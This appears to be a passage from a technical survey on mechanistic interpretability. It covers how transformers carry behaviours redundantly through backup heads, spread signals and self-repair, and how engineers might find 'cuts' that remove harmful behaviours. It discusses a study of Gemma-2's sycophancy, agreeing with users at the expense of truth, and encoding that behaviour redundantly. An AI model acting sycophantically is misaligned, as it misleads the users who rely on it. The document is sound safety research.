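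The max-flow min-cut theorem holds for this graph, but it doesn't support the conjecture. The edge from the singer to Ashcroft measures the effect of forgetting the singer completely, so it doesn't show that slight damage to the singer, as a side effect of forgetting Clijsters, passes on to Ashcroft. The measurements for people are also noisy, because a bug gave the images before and after unlearning different random starting points. A direct test would be to make the model forget Clijsters again, with extra training on pictures of the three intermediate people, and check whether its pictures of Ashcroft improve.

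## Redundancy: routes that single removals do not reveal

Redundancy means that more of the network must be cut to stop a harmful computation, and removing components one at a time can fail to reveal that redundancy. It takes several forms, which call for different cuts.

### Backups, parallel routes and spread signals

Suppose a behaviour has a score of 6 and counts as present while the score is at least 4. Here are three ways a model could produce that score:

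- Dormant backup: component A supplies all 6 points. Component B supplies nothing while A works, and 6 points once A is gone.
- Parallel routes: A and B each supply 6 points all the time, but the score can't rise above 6.
- Spread signal: six components supply 1 point each.

| Arrangement | Points lost after one removal | Points lost after removing every component | Removals in the smallest full cut |
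|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Parallel routes | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Spread signal | 1 | 6 | 3 |

A pass-or-fail test can't distinguish these arrangements, because no single removal brings the score below 4. Measuring the score itself identifies the spread signal, since each removal lowers it by one point and the losses add up. A dormant backup and a parallel route still give identical results under every combination of removals. An engineer can tell them apart only by measuring what B sends to the output while A is intact.

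One removal lowers the score when the signal is spread out. With a backup or a parallel route, the score doesn't fall until the second removal, which produces the whole effect. A search that chooses each removal by how much it lowers the score therefore has no basis for choosing the first one in those two cases. The disjoint-routes floor is right for A and B once the engineer knows about both, but it is too low for the spread signal, as it was for the behaviour that needed any three of five heads.

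### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-documented backups are for the earlier task of indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small gets about 80 percent of such sentences right.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained this behaviour with 26 attention heads in seven classes. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery* summarises the main steps:

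1. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first one and record that the name has already occurred.
2. S-inhibition heads at the end of the sentence read this record and steer later heads away from "John". (The S stands for subject.)
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit has three main name movers and eight backup name movers, which do the same job more strongly when the main three are removed. It also has negative name movers, which make the correct name less likely.

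*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how removing these heads changes the margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The intact model's average margin was 2.57, which makes "Mary" about 13 times as likely as "John".

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together | Margin left |
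|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 2.29 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 2.27 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.27 |

Within each group, the joint loss is close to the sum of the separate losses, so an engineer who tested the groups one at a time would see little sign of redundancy. Removing all eleven heads causes a loss of 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the separate losses. Of that loss, 0.72 appears only when both groups are removed. Losses from random sets of eleven heads were roughly additive.

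Which removals count as a cut depends on the threshold, as with an ADDER gate. With the threshold at a margin of 2, the behaviour persists if either group is removed but not if both are. At 2.4, removing either group ends it. Removing all eleven heads leaves about half the margin, and the model still answered 71 percent of prompts correctly without them.

The experimenters also measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the margin.

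| Heads | Intact model | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

So the eight backup heads already contribute in the intact model. This doesn't settle whether their later growth means that something switches on. Their contribution rises by 1.11 and that of the other 133 heads by 1.16, so the backups supply only about half of the replacement.

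Those 133 heads include the negative name movers, so part of the rise may come from heads that now suppress "Mary" less. A search for backups can mistake these heads for backups. When the experimenters ranked heads by how much their direct contribution grew, the top eight repeatedly included head 7 in layer 10, a negative name mover. An engineer trying to stop the behaviour would not want to remove a head that suppresses it.

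It may be better to cut earlier in the network. The name movers and their backups both depend on the earlier S-inhibition heads for information about which name to avoid. Removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered the margin by 1.31, as much as removing all eleven name movers and backups. Like $m$ in the earlier worked example, these heads sit where several routes meet, so a network can be redundant near the output without being redundant further back.

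### Removing the known part first

Wang and colleagues characterised the backups by removing the name movers and measuring the direct effects of the heads that remained. Conditional co-ablation turns this idea into a general procedure. The engineer supplies a set $S$ of components known to matter, called the primary set, and the procedure looks for candidates that matter more once $S$ is gone. It removes each candidate $u$ from the intact model, then removes it again from a model that has already lost $S$, and compares the two effects:

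$$\mathrm{score}(u)=\mathcal{E}\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset-z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

Here $z_M$ is the list of logits after removing the set $M$, and $z_\emptyset$ is the list for the intact model. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over the prompts. A change that raises every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged and has size zero.

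A component that is equally important in both conditions scores zero, and a backup scores high. The procedure doesn't require the correct answer to a prompt. For GPT-2 Small, with three heads in $S$ and 141 candidates, it takes 283 ablation runs per prompt. Testing every set of eight candidates would take about 3 trillion runs.

#### What measurements on the intact model can miss

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that some backups are invisible until the primary set is gone. The proof constructs a small model with output

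$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\big[q+(1-q)\,b\big]\,w,$$

where $w$ is a push towards the answer. The primary has $q=1$ while it is present and $q=0$ after its removal, and the backup likewise has $b=1$ or $b=0$. Another component, $n$, also has the value 1, but nothing reads it.

When $q=1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ is. The backup and the irrelevant component $n$ therefore have the same activation, no effect when removed, and zero gradient (the rate at which a small change in a component changes the output). When $q=0$, the bracket equals $b$, so removing the backup eliminates the push towards the answer, while removing $n$ still does nothing.

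This theorem describes what can happen in some model, and it covers only those three measurements, taken on each component separately. Other measurements on an intact model may do better. In GPT-2 Small, heads are often backups if their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers, or if they attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary". The attention test works only because researchers already know what a name mover does.

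A second theorem explains what the procedure measures. With a single primary $s$, the growth in a candidate's effect on the logits is exactly

$$\text{effect of removing both} - \text{effect of removing } s - \text{effect of removing } u,$$

which is the part of the damage that separate removals miss. With three primaries there are seven such terms, which link the candidate to each primary, each pair and all three together. The procedure measures their total without working out each one, although terms of opposite sign can cancel.

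Testing candidates one at a time after removing the primary can still miss backups that substitute for each other. Suppose either of two backups is enough once the primary is gone. When one is removed, the other takes over, so both score zero. Finding them would require removing candidates in pairs.

#### How well it found the known backups

The experimenters ranked the 141 candidates and checked whether the eight documented backups came near the top. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard gradient-based ranking of the intact model and 0.603 for single removals. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers, without subtracting the effects in the intact model, gave 0.758. With three other replacement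 values, conditional co-ablation scored from 0.961 to 0.974.

The ranking is less useful for planning a cut than its AUC of 0.941 suggests, because backups are rare. Only four of the eight documented backups were in the top eight, and about six were in the top 20. But some of the apparent mistakes may be backups that the original list left out. When the experimenters removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their original outputs, so that those heads couldn't take over, the margin fell by a further 0.90. It fell by a further 0.57 when they held the documented backups at their original outputs instead.

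Matched controls show that exposing the backups depends on removing the name movers, not just on damaging the model. The experimenters searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, size of the change in output and depth in the model. With these as the primary set, the AUC averaged only 0.40.

Wang and colleagues' labels also came from a removal experiment, which could favour a method based on removals. The experimenters therefore defined a second group of five dormant heads using only measurements on the intact model. Conditional co-ablation recovered these heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single removals.

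#### Finding backups and cutting the behaviour

The heads that best match the documented backups aren't necessarily the best ones to remove. The experimenters removed the name movers together with the top eight heads from several rankings.

| Heads removed with the name movers | Correct answers | Change in predictions on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 71% | 0.09 |
| Top eight from conditional co-ablation | 78% | 0.14 |
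| Top eight from the best gradient-based ranking of the intact model | 18% | 0.47 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The gradient-based ranking picked none of the documented backups, yet removing the heads it did pick nearly stopped the behaviour. It tends to favour earlier layers, so it may have found heads that both the name movers and the backups rely on. Removing these heads also changed predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing those picked by conditional co-ablation. An engineer would have to weigh this larger side effect against a much more complete removal of the behaviour.

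#### Results on other models

GPT-2 Small is the only model with a documented list of backups for this task. The experimenters tested eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on sequences of random tokens that repeat once, which a model can continue with its induction heads. They used the four strongest induction heads as the primary set, chose ten more heads with each method, and measured how much removing all fourteen hurt the model's predictions.

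Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing random heads across the eight models. But the method outperformed every alternative in only four of them. In three, including Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the heads with the largest effects when removed alone worked better. Heads that already matter in the intact model aren't dormant, so these experiments give less evidence of hidden backups than the GPT-2 result does.

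Another test compared the scores with how much each head helped the model recover after a removal. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, too weak for an engineer to rely on when choosing individual heads to remove.

#### The missing first step

Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set to start from. For indirect object identification, that set came from years of research, but an engineer facing a new harmful behaviour has to find the first route some other way.

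An incomplete set may be good enough. With only one of the three name movers in $S$, the AUC was still 0.94. Including irrelevant heads did more harm. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. When a route is uncertain, it is therefore probably better to start with a few well-tested components than with many suspected ones.

The method could also speed up the earlier search for a low-cost cut, which collected routes one by one. After removing a known route, the engineer could test the remaining components with the highest scores, add any confirmed backups to $S$ and repeat. Each round would reuse the measurements from the intact model. The search would still need an ablation test at the end, because low scores don't prove that no route is left.

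### How much redundancy varies

An engineer can't infer from one small model how much redundancy to expect in others. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found large differences among models that answer questions about images. They showed the models objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour each object usually is. They identified the attention heads that help a model answer "red" from memory, and ablated them to see whether the answer changed to "blue".

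| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by removing the group | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Answers flipped by the strongest single head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Share of the group's flips that no single head could cause | 85.5% | 35.3% |

Lietzow and colleagues call the answers in the last row compensated, but a signal spread across several units is a simpler explanation for many of them. Single removals still lowered the margin in favour of the remembered colour by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, whereas a perfect backup would have kept it unchanged. Comparing the group's effect on the margin with the sum of the single effects would show how much true backup exists. The difference between the models may also be partly due to unit size. Qwen-VL 7B has 784 attention heads and PaliGemma 3B has 208, so a typical head in Qwen-VL may contribute less.

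Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), a behaviour closer to safety work. They prompted Google's Gemma-2-9B-it to agree out of warmth, a wish for approval or a fear of conflict. Adding eight directions to the residual stream of a neutral run reproduced 98 percent of the shift towards approval-seeking, 86 percent of that towards warmth and 40 percent of that towards conflict avoidance. Removing such directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7 percent of the effect of zeroing the whole layer. Jain and colleagues conclude that the directions are sufficient but not necessary, because the model encodes sycophancy redundantly.

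The two sets of percentages are measured on different scales, however. Zeroing a whole layer disrupts much more than sycophancy, so 7 percent of that effect could still be a meaningful change in sycophancy. The directions were also removed in only one layer and at the last token, so later attention heads could still read the prompt that caused the sycophancy at earlier positions. The result shows that this removal was not a cut, but not how many separate routes a thorough removal would have to block.

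Their labels for pairs of heads can also mislead. They call two heads synergistic when removing both does much more damage than removing either, and redundant when the second removal adds little. But in GPT-2 Small, unexpectedly large joint damage was the sign of a backup, so in a pair labeled synergistic, one head may be a backup for the other. Heads labeled redundant may instead be consecutive steps on one route, as in an AND gate. Engineers comparing studies should look at the single and joint losses rather than rely on the word "redundant".

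Many heads can also share one channel. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights of six models to find a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that many heads read from or write to. Deleting it reduced the models' ability to continue repeated sequences by 82 to 96 percent. As with the choice between heads and edges, the amount of redundancy depends on what the engineer can remove. Here, a cut seems to require removing many induction heads but only two directions.

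### When a search finds no backup

If removing a component changes nothing, a backup may have taken over, or the component may never have mattered. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) give an example in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*. They found an attention head in an image model that attended to text stamped in the corner in 62 percent of 200 chest X-rays. A classifier that used such text might be recognising the hospital instead of the disease. When they removed the head from a classifier trained on X-rays, 4.9 percent of diagnoses changed for the affected images and 5.2 percent for the others. When they removed two more suspect heads, the figures were 9.8 and 11.7 percent.

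Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components also carry the signal, but their results are equally consistent with a classifier that doesn't use the text at all. They erased the text from the images, but then measured where the head attended, not whether the diagnosis changed. Measuring the diagnosis would be more informative, because erasing the text blocks every route from it at once. If the diagnoses stayed the same, the classifier would not be using the text, and there would be no routes to block.

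When a removal works, researchers face the opposite problem of finding out whether a backup remains. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for a backup in four language models, including GPT-2 Small. They used pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", which should lead to a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which should lead to a thing. They scored each model by how strongly it preferred about 400 to 450 nouns for people over a similar number of nouns for things.

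They ranked the edges in each model and replaced the signals on the top 20 with signals from the other prompt in the pair. This removed at least 94 percent of the difference in score between the prompts. No other set of 20 edges they tried removed more than 42 percent. They then deleted the top 20 edges from the graph and searched for a new circuit. The best one restored between 2 and 6 percent of the difference. After they deleted the entire original circuit, the best replacement restored less than 0.05 percent.

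The collapse after the first removal is stronger evidence against a backup than the failed search. If a backup had taken over, much of the behaviour would have survived, as it did when GPT-2 Small kept 89 percent of its margin after its name movers were removed. Here almost none of the behaviour survived, so there was little for a second search to find.

The replacement value is one of two features of the experiment that could still have hidden a backup. An edge that carries a signal from the "blinded" prompt pushes the model towards naming a thing, and a backup might only cancel that push. A backup that responds to a missing signal might not respond, because the signal is present but wrong. Repeating the experiment with zero or mean ablation would test this.

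The other is the position of the cut. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the most important in the animacy circuits. Changing what it carries could deprive every later component, including any backups, of correct information about the verb. The models could then have many redundant routes in their later layers and still show none in this test. A shared early connection would be a good target for an interdictor if removing it did little other damage, but swapping in a signal from a nearly identical prompt doesn't measure that damage.

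Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup might appear only with a different objective, different data or a much larger set of edges. How much their null result should count depends on how often the search would find a backup that exists. Suppose an engineer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a backup, and the search never reports one falsely. A failed search lowers that probability to 33 percent if the search finds half of all real backups, and to 9 percent if it finds nine in ten.

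Researchers could estimate that rate by running the search on a circuit whose backups are already known. In GPT-2 Small, they could remove the three name movers, apply the animacy study's search to indirect object identification, and count how many of the eight backups it finds. If it missed most of them, they would have little reason to trust it on a harmful behaviour whose backups nobody has mapped.

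## How the rest of the model responds to a cut

In an interdiction problem, the follower inspects the damaged network and chooses the best remaining routes. In self-repair, every later component applies the same function as before to its altered inputs, so there is no such choice.

A forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) is therefore a weaker opponent than the follower in the theory, who by definition does at least as well as any fixed response. Later components can even make a cut more effective, because some of them depend on the missing signal and fail without it. An engineer can also observe the response by running the ablated model. Experimenters evaluate the true-or-false function $F$ from the section on routes and cuts this way, so $F$ already includes the response. Self-repair within a run therefore means that the effect of ablating several components isn't the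 sum of their individual effects, but it doesn't add a second player to the problem.

Which component to remove next still depends on what caused the repair. A backup that has taken over belongs in the cut, but a component that now suppresses the behavior less, like the negative name movers, does not.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a definition that covers both cases. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving aside anything that later components do with that output. Self-repair is the difference between two changes that an ablation causes:

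$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{logit} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They studied a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effect of every other layer changed.

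For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the logit of the model's answer by less than the layer's direct effect. The drop should have been at least that large, since later layers also lose an input they might need. Ablating the attention heads in layer 18, for example, caused those in layer 20 to raise the answer's logit more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's favoured answer, and after an ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the loss.

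The response was most predictable after ablations at layer 23, where the size of the removed direct effect explained 92 percent of the variation in how later layers responded. Almost all of that response came from MLP layers suppressing the answer less, so even in this model, much of the repair didn't involve a new head taking over.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups might come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that ordinary training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would encourage robustness in the same way.

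They also describe two toy circuits that illustrate the problem. Suppose a component outputs $x$, which normally equals $u$, and a later component adds $f$, giving $y = x + f$. In the first circuit, $f = -x$, so the later component erases whatever the earlier one writes. In the second, $f = 0$ when $x = u$ and $f = u$ otherwise, so the later component is a backup. Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in both circuits. In the first, $y$ was already zero and there was no behaviour to stop, while in the second, $y$ stays at $u$ and the behaviour continues in full.

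### Rescaling and anti-erasure

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They tested several families of models, using a million tokens of text for most of the smaller ones. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, the rest of the model might make up for none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of the self-repair, and identified two that contribute.

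One is layer normalisation, the rescaling step that earlier formulas left out. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything that remains gets larger. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it except this step, the change in the logit is

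$$\Delta\,\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\,\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 1, and removing the head makes $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 1 = -0.72$. The 2 percent rescaling offsets 0.28 of the expected loss of 1, even though no other component has changed its output.

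Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most. They treat this figure as rough because they had to clip each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average. The effect also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, the ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91 percent of the tokens where that head matters most with resample ablation, and on all of them with zero ablation.

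The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated one head and looked at the 11,008 neurons of the final MLP layer. In over 40 percent of cases, a single neuron restored at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect. The neurons involved changed with the text. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 percent of tokens, so one short list of neurons wouldn't cover all prompts.

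An interdictor doesn't need to block either mechanism. Rescaling isn't a component that could produce the behaviour by itself. In the anti-erasure example, the head and neuron together supplied only 0.3, and all of that is gone after the cut.

Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, for cases where another head does take over. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft answer that each layer refines. If an engineer ablates the head that would have moved a name to the output, the cue to move a name is still in the stream, and a later head can respond to it by moving the name. They found support for this in GPT-2 Small, where the backup name movers also move names in other kinds of text. The backups also moved names on the original task when the experimenters gave them the stream that the main name movers read. However, induction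 heads didn't seem to have any such replacement, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They propose that later components always respond to an important signal in proportion to its strength, and that an ablation only makes this response visible.

The experiment tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) on judging whether statements are true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. Each answer's score was its verdict margin, the average logit of words like "true" minus that of words like "false", with the sign reversed for false statements.

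Each of the four models had a small core of neurons that supports the right verdict on both kinds of statement, with one neuron in Llama and two in each of the others. Giving the core the activation it has on the partner statement reduced the total effect on the verdict by 52.7 percent in Llama and by up to 56.6 percent in the others. On average, all four models still gave the right answer.

#### Measuring the dose

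Let $m$ be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements in a pair, and let $\Delta$ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement in question. The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it carries no information about the verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's activation. Replacing the activation with any fixed value $v$ is a dose of $2(m-v)/\Delta$.

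Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes beyond the activation for "false". On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the neuron's usual signal. In both cases, setting the neuron to zero sends the rest of the model a signal for "false" rather than no signal. Mean ablation is close to a dose of 0 on average, but pairs with a small $\Delta$ can receive a very large dose. The dose from resample ablation depends on which prompt the replacement came from.

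This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, since each random replacement would be a different dose. Nobody has checked this on ordinary text, which doesn't come in matched pairs.

#### Counterweights and relays

The next step measures how much a later neuron or direction $r$ contributes at each dose. With the core held at $\lambda$, the experimenters swap $r$'s activation for its value on the partner statement, where they have dosed the core in the same way, and record how much of the verdict margin disappears. That amount is $E_r(\lambda)$, and it follows roughly a straight line:

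$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly $r$ responds to the core, and $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the core carries no signal. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, $r$ is a counterweight, which works against the core. If $\gamma_r$ is positive, $r$ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

One of Mistral's counterweights has $\text{own}_r$ and $\gamma_r$ both close to −0.40 on true statements.

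| Dose to the core | Part that follows the core | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| +½ | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0 (no signal) | 0 | −0.40 |
| −½ | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| −1 (partner's activation) | +0.40 | 0 |

This neuron's measured contribution was −0.77 in the intact model and +0.02 at a dose of −1. It pushes against the right answer throughout most of the range, but less so as the core weakens. To someone who had only deleted the core, this change would look like the neuron compensating for the deletion. At negative doses, the core pushes towards the wrong answer, so a neuron that counteracts the core begins to push towards the right one.

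#### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues picked candidates by the words their outputs promote or suppress, such as "true" or "fake", before running any ablations. Of the 81 candidates that come after the core, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Another seven had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed the cut-off. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for the rest of the model, since these candidates all obviously relate to truth or falsity.

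The 68 components respond to the core, but the test that counted them concerned only the slope, so their responses may not be linear. To check, Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each component's contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted the new ones with about a quarter of the lines' squared error, so the responses curve slightly. Beyond a dose of −1 they level off, and only 10 of the 68 components stayed on their lines.

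Other evidence supports the claim that the responses exist before any damage. The more closely the core's output aligns with what a later component reads, according to the weights alone, the steeper that component's slope tends to be (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82). This alignment doesn't show whether the component is a counterweight or a relay. The same components also responded in versions of the models from before instruction training.

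Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30 percent, because swapping an activation doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, as deleting it does.

They also tested the law on the name-mover circuit in GPT-2 Small, using two of the three main name movers as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads come late enough to receive the core's output. Seven of them (five backups, the third name mover and one negative name mover) followed the law, all with negative slopes. The negative name mover's slope was −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The last, a second negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when they also controlled the first one, so one counterweight had been distorting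 another's response.

### Recruitment or release

Self-repair may occur because damage activates a backup or because it reduces existing suppression of the behaviour. Deletion alone often can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose a component contributes 10 points to a behaviour, but deleting it lowers the score by only 3. Either a counterweight was subtracting 7 points in proportion to the signal, or a backup supplies 7 points once the signal falls below half its normal strength.

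| Signal left | Points lost with the counterweight | Points lost with the backup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0% | 3 | 3 |

The two explanations predict the same effect from full deletion but different effects at the halfway point. Ahmad and colleagues' measurements at intermediate doses seem to fit the gradual response, which is good evidence against a sharp switch in the components they tested.

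A gradual response is weaker evidence against backups in general, because a backup can also respond gradually. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a small model for its proof, in which removing the backup reduces the behaviour by $1-q$, where $q$ is the strength of the primary component. The proof needs only $q=1$ and $q=0$, but if $q$ can take values in between, the backup follows the dose law exactly. It contributes nothing in the intact model, and its slope is −1. It meets Ahmad and colleagues' definition of a counterweight, even though it never opposes the behaviour.

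An engineer should therefore look at the sign of the contribution as well as the slope. As the core's signal disappears, the contribution of the Mistral neuron in the table above goes from −0.80 to −0.40, so it is released opposition. The fitted line for another Mistral neuron, averaged over true and false statements, also has a negative slope, but it goes from about 0 to about +0.10, so that neuron behaves like a backup. So do the backup name movers, which already helped to produce "Mary" in the intact model and helped more without the main ones. Ahmad and colleagues are probably right that these heads were responding to the name movers all along, but that doesn't mean they opposed the behaviour.

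#### How much of each

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the two kinds of repair separately. They used the same task about Mary and John, and ablated the heads that retrieve the right name. They then split the repair into three parts:

- release, from heads known to push down whichever word the model currently favours;
- the net change in what all the other heads and MLP layers contribute;
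- rescaling.

In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, ablating ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Release supplied 0.32, the other components supplied 0.51, and rescaling accounted for most of the rest. The 0.51 may include some release, because any suppressor missing from the list of known ones counts as an "other" component.

The mixture varied greatly among the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data in the same order. The experimenters adjusted the ablations to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each model.

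| Model | Direct loss | Release | Other components | Rescaling | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

A negative fall means the margin rose. In the smallest model, repair was mostly release. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it came from other components, especially a single attention head. The largest model had little release and little repair from other components, so most of the damage reached the output.

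The two kinds of repair can also substitute for each other. When the experimenters held that single head in the 1-billion-parameter model at its normal output, so that it couldn't compensate, the margin fell by only 0.10. When they also held the suppressing heads fixed in the same way, the margin fell by 1.04. The suppressing heads must therefore have been suppressing less when only the backup head was held fixed. An engineer who blocked only one of these responses would conclude that it hardly mattered.

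The backups and suppressors respond to different effects of an ablation. When Gupta and colleagues hid the ablated heads' output from the backups but left it available to the rest of the model, the backups hardly changed, so they seem to respond to the ablation's effects elsewhere in the model. The suppressors weakened when they lost this input directly.

Neither explanation covers all the evidence. Release accounts well for the late MLP layers in Chinchilla, the anti-erasure neurons and most of the repair in Pythia 410M. It also explains why self-repair appears in models trained without dropout, since suppressors are useful in the intact model. But it doesn't explain why the attention heads in Chinchilla's layer 20 pushed harder towards the answer, or why one head in Pythia 1B more than made up for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out components that switch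 on only after an ablation.

### Deleting a component or turning it down

An engineer can weaken a component instead of deleting it, and which is better depends partly on what causes the self-repair. If the response is proportional, halving the signal achieves half of what deletion would, so self-repair gives no reason to prefer either, and the choice depends on how much each would reduce the model's usefulness. If a backup switches on at some threshold, weakening the component can do more than deleting it, as in the example where halving the signal removed 5 points and deleting it removed 3. Measuring the behaviour with the signal at several strengths would show which case applies.

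Self-repair also happens when a component is weakened rather than removed. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia 410M at very low precision. The heads kept working, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the margin fell by only 0.54.

Increasing the dose can also bring diminishing returns. In Gemma, Ahmad and colleagues increased it in equal steps, beyond the partner's activation and up to four times the full swap. On true statements, the margin fell by 2.85 logits at the first step, then by 2.38, 1.09 and 0.54. During the first step, the model's strongest counterweight had switched from opposing the original verdict to supporting it. In Llama, where the counterweights are much weaker, the drops in margin didn't shrink. Diminishing returns might also occur when an engineer tries to remove a harmful behaviour by zeroing a component whose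 normal activation is far from zero, since that can amount to a large negative dose.

Besides removing backups and leaving suppressors in place, an engineer could hold a suppressor at its normal output so that it keeps working at full strength. In Pythia 410M, holding both the backups and the suppressors at their normal outputs turned a cut that had slightly raised the margin into one that lowered it by 0.73. Using this method in deployment would require running the intact model on every prompt first to get the normal outputs.

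These experiments all concern names, facts and ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the same account explains partial recovery after someone removes a model's refusals or makes it unlearn something. The Pythia results are also a reason not to test a cut on a small model and then apply it to a large one, since the same loss of signal left the margin slightly higher at 410 million parameters but more than half a logit lower at 12 billion.

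## When removing a few parts is enough

A cheap cut removes few components and loses little usefulness. The theory suggests a short argument that cheap cuts should rarely last:

1. To stop a behaviour for good, an engineer has to block every route that can carry it.
2. Routes with no component in common each need their own removal, and each removal loses some usefulness.
3. A component that all the harmful routes share would stop them in one removal, but removing it is cheap only if useful computation doesn't need it.
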